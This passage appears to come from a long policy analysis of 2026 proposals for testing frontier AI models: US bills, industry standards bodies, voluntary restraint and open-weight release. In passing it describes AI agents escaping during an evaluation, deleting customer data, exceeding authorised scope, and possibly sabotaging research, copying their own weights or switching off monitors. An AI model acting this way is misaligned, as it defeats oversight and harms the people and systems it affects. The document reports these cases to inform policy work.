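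Under the proposal, developers would test their own models and publish summaries, and at least one qualified independent evaluator would review the findings. Press coverage inaccurately described this as mandatory independent testing. The process is close to how the FDA works, but an evaluator who only reads the developer's results could miss whatever the developer didn't think to test.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power to stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in losses, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal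 judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill probably wouldn't stop the sale of a coding agent that deleted one customer's database in every hundred.

The draft doesn't include AI-accelerated AI development, one of the framework's four dangers, among the grounds for stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

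In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi accuses Anthropic of giving up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He quotes a milder judgement from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, but says that limiting emergency powers might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

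The Commerce Department's letter in June gave Anthropic reason for such distrust. Requiring a judge's approval would make a repeat harder, and courts can issue emergency orders quickly. The draft's high threshold for harm seems to weaken it more than the requirement for a judge's approval does.

### The four bills

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican), is the narrowest of the four. MeriTalk reports that it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

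Jacobs drew up the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat. Hashim and colleagues consider it stronger than Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act or Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. By late November, Trahan had released only a section-by-section summary of her revision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the table relies on her July bill for some details.

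| Choice | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Covered" foundation models, under rules the Commerce Department writes | Frontier models | Advanced AI models | Models of the largest frontier developers (July bill) |
| What the test covers | Help with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Safety standards the government sets | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards (July bill); no binding federal safety standards |
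| Who tests | The NSA | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before release and after substantial changes; 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Before internal as well as external deployment | Before release | Through evaluators working inside the companies (July bill) |
| If the model fails | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment | The Commerce secretary can block release | The developer gets no approval and cannot release it | The government can block a dangerous model |

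The bills differ most in what they treat as a test. In the July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an assessment is a licensed organisation's review of whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. A developer with a good procedure could pass and still have a bad model. The NSA would examine the model itself, but only for a short list of dangers. That list doesn't include whether a coding agent stays within its instructions. Nor does it include the model's benefits, which the FDA would consider for a drug. An agent that finds security flaws can help people repair them as well as exploit them.

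Supporters of independent verification organisations think private testers can adapt faster than a statute. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. If developers pick and pay their verifiers, a strict one risks losing its next contract, and competition could push standards down. Anthropic's draft forbids payments tied to an evaluation's result, but a verifier could still worry about being replaced.

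The SAFE draft avoids that problem by using government staff, but the government would have to hire people whom the companies can usually pay more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another federal proposal, says that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist, and expects them to take several years to build. All four bills face some version of this problem.

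As far as the published descriptions show, none of the bills described here would set a standard design for the sandbox. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters is more specific about where testing would happen. It would require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Nobody has yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it would also require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more.

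Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need up to four Republican votes. It would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The American AI Security Act and the SAFE draft have Republican sponsors, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined her revised version by early December.

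### A model submitted on day 0

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force and a company wants to release its new coding agent. The company gives the NSA access to the model and the required documents. The agency then has 30 days, or 60 if it gets the extension.

If the reviewers finish on day 30 and recommend nothing, the company can release the model. The review will have delayed the release by at most a month, and perhaps less if the company was still preparing the launch.

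Suppose instead that the reviewers find the agent can break into a hospital's network when a user disguises the request as a security exercise. On day 30 they recommend better safeguards, which take the company three weeks to build, until day 51. The bill also requires a review before a company deploys a substantially modified model, so the Commerce Department would have to decide in its rules whether this repair counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the company may have to wait until day 81, or day 111 with an extension. A rule that counted every repair would discourage companies from making optional ones.

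In the third case, the NSA doesn't finish its review in time. The bill then lets the company release the agent on day 30, or day 60 with an extension, even if the reviewers are halfway through an alarming test.

Suppose three companies submit models on the same day and the NSA has one team, which needs 30 days for each. The team finishes the first on day 30 and the second on day 60. The extended deadline for the third also expires on day 60, so that company can release its model before the team has looked at it. The deadline stops an understaffed agency from holding up releases indefinitely, but how well the public is protected depends on how many reviewers Congress pays for.

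Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the third company would have to keep waiting. Supporters of licensing accept this delay to avoid unreviewed releases, but it is also one of the main arguments for voluntary testing.

### Whether release is too late

Some people who worry a great deal about AI think these bills mostly apply too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the evaluation group METR, argues that testing before public release, such as crash tests and clinical trials, suits products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so METR compares it to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which are placed under strict security long before anyone uses them.

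Theft is the simplest danger. Once a company has trained a model, someone can steal the weights and run them elsewhere. A test at release comes too late to prevent an earlier theft. The company can stop misuse through its servers by ending public access, and misuse by its staff by ending internal use, but the weights can still be stolen. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than deployment.

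Employees could also misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. They may have access to a version without the safeguards that customers get, and a test run after months of internal use cannot undo any misuse that has already happened.

METR also worries that a model might pursue goals nobody intended. An agent inside the company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or try to win human supporters, and it could do some of this during training. The release test might eventually find the problem, unless the model had already interfered with the people or systems doing the testing.

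When METR published this, the argument about misbehaving models was largely a forecast, but by the summer of 2026 there was better evidence for it. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the internal deployment of a model meant to work on a single task for a long time. A law that required tests only before public release would not yet have applied. OpenAI paused the deployment on its own, which suggests that internal oversight can work, but outsiders had to rely on the company to notice the problem, act on it and tell them.

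The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence because it did harm outside OpenAI. It began during OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would therefore not cover a breach like this one.

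METR considers testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent outside users from abusing a model, but insufficient. It recommends that developers also test models at least before widespread internal use, forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal use, and tell the public how they make these decisions. California's experts also want tests to begin before release. Their proposals of 18 November would require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

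The SAFE draft addresses much of METR's concern. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could deploy it, giving them a chance to find an agent that ignores its limits before it gets access to real code and passwords. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight and make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop a model. These powers would apply during training, which a deployment test comes too late to affect.

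A testing requirement would do less to prevent theft. Evaluators can discover that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but testing doesn't make it harder to steal. The government's safety standards would also have to cover the security of the weights, as Anthropic's framework explicitly does. Detecting insider misuse likewise requires continuous monitoring of who uses the model and for what. On-site evaluators may help if they can see the monitoring records.

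The drafters also need to define when internal deployment begins. Engineers may try many unfinished versions of a model during training. Fully testing each one would be very slow, but if only the finished version were tested, engineers would already have been using the model for months. METR's phrase "widespread internal usage" is a reasonable compromise, but a handful of engineers with access to important systems could do considerable damage before use became widespread. Earlier testing wouldn't by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents escaped during a test.

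A more immediate limitation is that most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the requirement to submit models for testing before internal use would probably not begin until September 2028. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but would first have to learn that a model inside a company was dangerous.

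## The case for voluntary tests and a standards body

Supporters of voluntary testing doubt that a statute can keep up with changes in how models need to be tested. If the SAFE draft's testing duty began in September 2028, evaluators would probably need very different tests from the ones they use now. Supporters also argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do, that developers will train models to pass a fixed test, and that delay helps foreign rivals.

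In June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace with AI, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). If a law required every coding agent to attempt fifty hacking tasks, a regulator could no longer use the results to tell which agents are more dangerous once every new agent completed all fifty. Congress would then have to amend the law to add harder tasks.

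The bills in Congress mostly avoid this problem by leaving the choice of tests to an agency or a verifier. Private standards can be slow too. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of companies' safety policies with international standards, found that the standards often remain abstract and lag behind frontier AI development. A standards body would need to be much quicker than existing ones to have an advantage over a regulator.

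National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. The article favours independent auditors, who can check whether a company's controls work without a regulator having to design them. Its argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but Congress could still make the audits compulsory.

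Fixed tests are also vulnerable to overfitting. A developer that knows the 200 scenarios in which its agent must leave a planted password alone can train the agent until it passes them all, but the agent may still use the password in a 201st. Testers usually address this by keeping some tests secret, which a government tester could do as easily as a private one.

The Trump administration's case rests mostly on competition with foreign rivals. Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and has resented anything that could hinder it, AP reports. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". But officials privately admit that they can't leave the industry entirely alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and in June they had already intervened against Anthropic without a settled procedure.

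### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a more orderly process. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes that the United States establish a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under federal oversight. The AI industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading experts and pay for a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led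 global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further, saying that independent members should be in the majority.

The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whichever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
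3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter, and retires those that have become too easy. Developers help to write the tests at first, but the body later creates secret ones of its own.
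5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.
6. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", passing it becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market.

If the body found that a coding agent tries to switch off its own monitor, the developer could still release the agent during the voluntary phase, but after the sixth step could not release it in the United States until it passed.

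The plan is therefore a route to compulsory testing, which Hassabis thinks "could quickly follow" once the tests work. He doesn't say who would decide that they work, or by when. A developer that helped write the tests could keep insisting that they weren't ready. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. The real opponents of compulsory testing are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They publicly opposed a public-private regulator that the White House was considering, and the draft executive order stalled, according to 李's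 *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the news site The Information.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that in September the three were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers remained unsettled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself.

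### Independence and Chinese developers

FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join it. FINRA can fine or expel members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. The companies' planned authority would also be private but would lack the federal oversight, and a developer that disliked a result could presumably leave.

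Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has said much the same about voluntary regimes in general, TechCentral reports: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He notes that the international bodies that set banking and anti-money-laundering standards succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties. California's expert group wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, Random Lengths News reports.

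An independent majority on the board would help, but the standards body would still depend on the companies for money and, in its early years, for help writing its tests. A compulsory levy would make it more independent than voluntary contributions, which a dissatisfied company could withhold.

Some critics worry more about the government's influence than the industry's. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the export-control order against Anthropic "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. A standards body wouldn't remove that power, so the Commerce Department could still issue such an order to a developer that had passed every test.

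An industry body without government backing also has an antitrust problem, because competitors that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The newsletter suggests that the White House accord may give the companies some protection, since it commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. But a coordinated slowdown would be much harder to defend than a shared test.

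It is also unclear why Chinese developers would heed an American standards body, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes. They could decline while testing was voluntary, but those that wanted American customers would have a reason to take part once it became a condition of market access.

Market access gives the body much less influence over a developer that publishes its weights. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his latest model openly. The United States could forbid American businesses to use an untested model, but a criminal could still download it. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. If he is right, the body he proposes would have little time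 to become compulsory and win over Chinese developers.

### What a month's delay would cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a 30-day delay equals about 1.2 points of progress. Open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed models by roughly four months. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead.

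However, the loss would not grow with each new model. If a company trains its next model while reviewers examine the current one, each release comes a month later, but the company improves its models as fast as before. Its staff can also keep using the model during the review. Customers would wait longer and the company would lose a month's sales, but American developers' technical lead might hardly shrink.

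The review can also overlap with work the company has to do anyway. If preparing a launch takes three weeks after the model is finished, a 30-day review adds only nine days, or about a third of a point. This assumes the company has a final version to submit. If engineers are still changing the safeguards, reviewers may have to repeat some tests.

Queues could make the delay much longer. Six developers that each released four models a year would submit 24. A team that needs 30 days for each model can review about 12 a year, so two teams could barely keep up. Second reviews of repaired models would add to the queue. In the worst case described earlier, the company waits until day 111, which uses up nearly all of the four-month lead.

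The improvised interventions of summer 2026 each lasted less than 30 days. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks over its suspended models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in early July after restricting it in late June. But neither company knew in advance how long it would wait. A review with a deadline is easier to plan around, which may help explain why so many executives liked Hassabis's plan.

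Delay is also a weaker argument against requiring tests than it first appears. Hassabis's voluntary review could last 30 days, the same as the standard review in the American AI Security Act. A voluntary review is only faster if the company can refuse it or leave early, and companies would be most tempted to do that when a rival was about to release a model or the early results looked bad.

### Who would do the testing

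Little public data exists on the capacity of government evaluators, and most of it is old. *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports that the taskforce that became UK AISI had an initial budget of £100 million, that Singapore's institute gets S$10 million a year, and that South Korea planned to employ at least 30 people at its own. These figures give a rough idea of scale, but they don't show how many frontier models an institute could test at once, or how quickly.

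In the United States, some members of the companies' working group think CAISI may lack the resources for increasingly complex tests, 李 reports. Some want to add to CAISI's existing tests, though the group hasn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal regulation would strengthen CAISI and override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

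Industry funding is the most practical part of Hassabis's plan, since the companies can afford salaries and computing power that a government agency would struggle to match. But Congress could also charge developers a fee to fund a public tester, just as drug companies' fees already fund much of the FDA's work. The need for industry money therefore doesn't settle whether the tester should be private.

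Testing could burden small developers more because much of its cost is fixed. If preparing for a review cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord describes teams and committees that the largest developers already have, so turning it into law would mostly burden their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out rivals.

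Legislators can reduce the burden with exemptions. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hassabis would instead base exemptions on a model's capability. A start-up with an ordinary model would be exempt, but one that built a frontier model would face the same review as Google and might need help with the cost. The large companies that fund the body might also set the thresholds to suit themselves.

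### The record of voluntary restraint

The case for leaving decisions to developers is stronger if they hold back dangerous models without a law requiring it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release after its internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

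It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done under less pressure. It decided to shelve GPT-6 Astra's successor two months after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, when members of Congress were already proposing emergency shutdown powers. It also still had Astra to sell, so shelving the successor cost it less than withholding its only flagship would have.

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

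The change is reasonable in that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. But companies are most likely to skimp on safety when competition is close, and that is when the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to stopping. This is a fairly strong argument for a rule that binds every leading developer, which Anthropic itself went on to propose in June.

New pledges have the same gap. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go wrong. When BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

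*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety commitments of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

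| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
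| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare each company with the best existing practice in AI. A company that matched that practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven got zero for involving internal auditors.

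The study measures what companies write, which may differ from what they do. A company could score well by making promises it didn't keep, or badly because it was careful but had a short document. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores predate Anthropic's February revision, so Anthropic gets credit for its old policy.

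Even so, the wording of these documents now matters legally, because California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has said only that it "may consider" pausing development is unlikely to violate its framework by continuing.

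## The case for open release, and how it compares

Supporters of open release want developers to be free to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can study, change or run the model without asking permission. They dislike both testing laws, which let a regulator decide who may use a frontier model, and voluntary schemes, which leave that decision to the developer.

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies made this case to American lawmakers in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Signing doesn't commit a company to publishing anything, and OpenAI and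 Google still keep their leading models closed.

Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of these models could raise chip sales at firms such as Nvidia. But closed developers profit when customers have no free alternative, so commercial interest doesn't settle the argument.

### What its supporters argue

The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. When anyone can examine a program, many people look for its faults and some publish fixes. The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

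The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can read source code and point to the faulty line, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way. Still, researchers with the weights can do things that a hosted service rarely allows, such as recording the model's internal activity, retraining it to see which behaviours disappear, or repeating an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI may get similar access, but only because OpenAI agreed to it.

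The comparison is weakest for repairs. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in a web server, the people who run it want the fix, but if a developer publishes a new version of its model that no longer helps with break-ins, a criminal will keep the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore helps more with faults that hurt the model's own users, such as a coding agent deleting their files, than with abilities that some users want to abuse.

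The best evidence for open release comes from the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said American frontier models refused to help it investigate because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Safeguards can't easily distinguish someone who wrote a piece of malicious code from someone who found it on a server. Developers of hosted models can vet defenders and give them a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

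Mark Zuckerberg gives the general form of this argument in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He writes that if only one person had a superhuman ability to hack, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and repair flaws everywhere. He expects defenders to have the advantage because they will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models.

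Whether he is right depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that 10,000 hospitals and town councils use. Defenders have to get the fix to all 10,000, because an attacker can exploit any one that hasn't installed it. Zhipu claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, but somebody still has to fix them. Axios also reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

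Zuckerberg accepts that critical systems need time to catch up. He proposes that developers share unfinished versions of their models with the government during training and lend it engineers to fix the flaws these versions reveal. The government could start work earlier than if it reviewed the finished model, and the release would go ahead on schedule. But nobody could stop the release if the repairs took longer than expected, and the unfinished version might lack some of the final model's abilities.

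Open weights also give customers more control. A bank could run the coding agent on its own machines without sending its private code to the developer. It would keep the agent even if the developer raised its prices, went out of business or received a letter like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. But the developer couldn't see whether anyone at the bank was misusing the agent.

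Zuckerberg wants similar privacy for hosted agents, through a mode in which Meta could not see a user's information. He also wants developers to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. These aims conflict, because a company would need to see users' information to report misuse.

His main concern is the concentration of power. He argues that the most dangerous course would be for the leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A licensing law that covers only public release could contribute to this, because a company that is refused a licence still has the model and its staff can go on using it. The refusal could leave that company with abilities nobody else has. The SAFE draft reduces this problem by also covering internal deployment.

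But publishing the weights doesn't give everyone equal power. According to Forkast, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. If each takes one byte, the model needs 744 gigabytes of memory, or about ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A medium-sized company can afford these chips, but most individuals would have to rent them. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer can run on a computer with a single graphics card, but it is much smaller than the leading models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

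Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued for broad access in a staff memo that Bloomberg reviewed. He prefers shared oversight to technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. The article also reports that 100 cybersecurity experts signed a letter against Washington's restrictions on a frontier model. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway.

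These arguments are compatible with testing. The July letter's signatories call for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and ask the government to invest in shared evaluation tools. They object to restricting open models before anyone has shown harm, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Zuckerberg takes a similar view of biological and chemical weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and says developers should change their approach if harmful examples appear.

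That would be a sensible policy for a hosted model, which the developer can change the next day. With open weights, the developer can no longer respond by the time harm is first demonstrated. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The case for publishing a particular model therefore depends heavily on how much additional harm its release could cause.

### Marginal risk

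Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of break-in and 20 succeed. If publishing a new model would raise that number to 25, its marginal risk is five successful break-ins a year. If another public model has already raised the number to 25, the new one has no marginal risk, even if its test results are alarming.

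Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers already buy malicious models, stolen access keys and prompts for getting around safeguards. With GLM-5.2, they can download the model and build their own versions instead. Part of the model's marginal risk is therefore that it makes crime cheaper and easier. Experts cited by CyberScoop expect low-level criminals to gain the most, because they previously lacked the skill or money for serious attacks. But researchers told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

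The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on how capable the model is compared with those already available. If it is weaker than the best open-weight model, publishing it adds very little risk. If it is stronger than every open model but weaker than some hosted ones, the risk depends on the hosted models' safeguards. If attackers can easily get around those safeguards, the open model gives them little they don't already have. Better safeguards on hosted models increase the marginal risk of publishing an equally capable open one, because it would give attackers something they couldn't easily get otherwise.

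Releasing a model that is more capable than any public model makes all of that extra capability newly available. Defenders also haven't seen how people misuse a similar model, so the developer can rely only on its own tests.

It can be hard to tell which case applies. In August 2026 Zhipu reported that its new GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat the leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By Zhipu's own measurements, which are the source for both results, GLM-5.3 trailed those two on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

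Considering only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose there are 20 break-ins a year, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds five more. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total rises to 70. OpenAI's researchers warned about this in 2025 and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

Developers can also argue that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, so waiting would achieve little. This is often true, but only because other developers reason the same way. A testing rule would weaken this excuse if it bound all of them, but not if it bound only one.

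### What a developer can still control

Zhipu itself delayed publishing GLM-5.3. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and would let only selected security partners use it in controlled environments. Tang's objection to technological barriers evidently did not rule out a temporary one. The table compares what a developer controls under each kind of release.

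| Control | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers can examine the model together with its safeguards, and test again after every change | Testers also have to consider what others may turn the model into; later tests can't change copies that people have already downloaded |
| Enlarging access in stages | The developer can stop at any step | The developer can do this on its own servers first, but publication makes the model available to everyone at once |
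| Watching outputs | The developer can monitor whatever passes through its servers | The developer can't watch copies running elsewhere; a cloud provider may be able to watch those it hosts |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can end access for everyone, at some cost to its customers | The developer can stop distributing the weights, but existing copies keep working |

Developers of open-weight models rely heavily on testing before publication, which is a strong reason for any testing law to cover them. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that do pose such risk must still carry out the evaluations in Article 55.

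American policy may be moving the other way. A Reuters report in The Straits Times cites two unnamed sources who said the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. If they are right, the federal framework leaves out the models that companies can't withdraw once they are released. The government still tests some open models, though. The Decoder reports that CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2.

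### Testing what others could turn a model into

Before publishing a model, a developer usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can then fine-tune the model (train it further on material they choose), which may remove the refusals. Testing only the published version could therefore be badly misleading.

OpenAI tried to deal with this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

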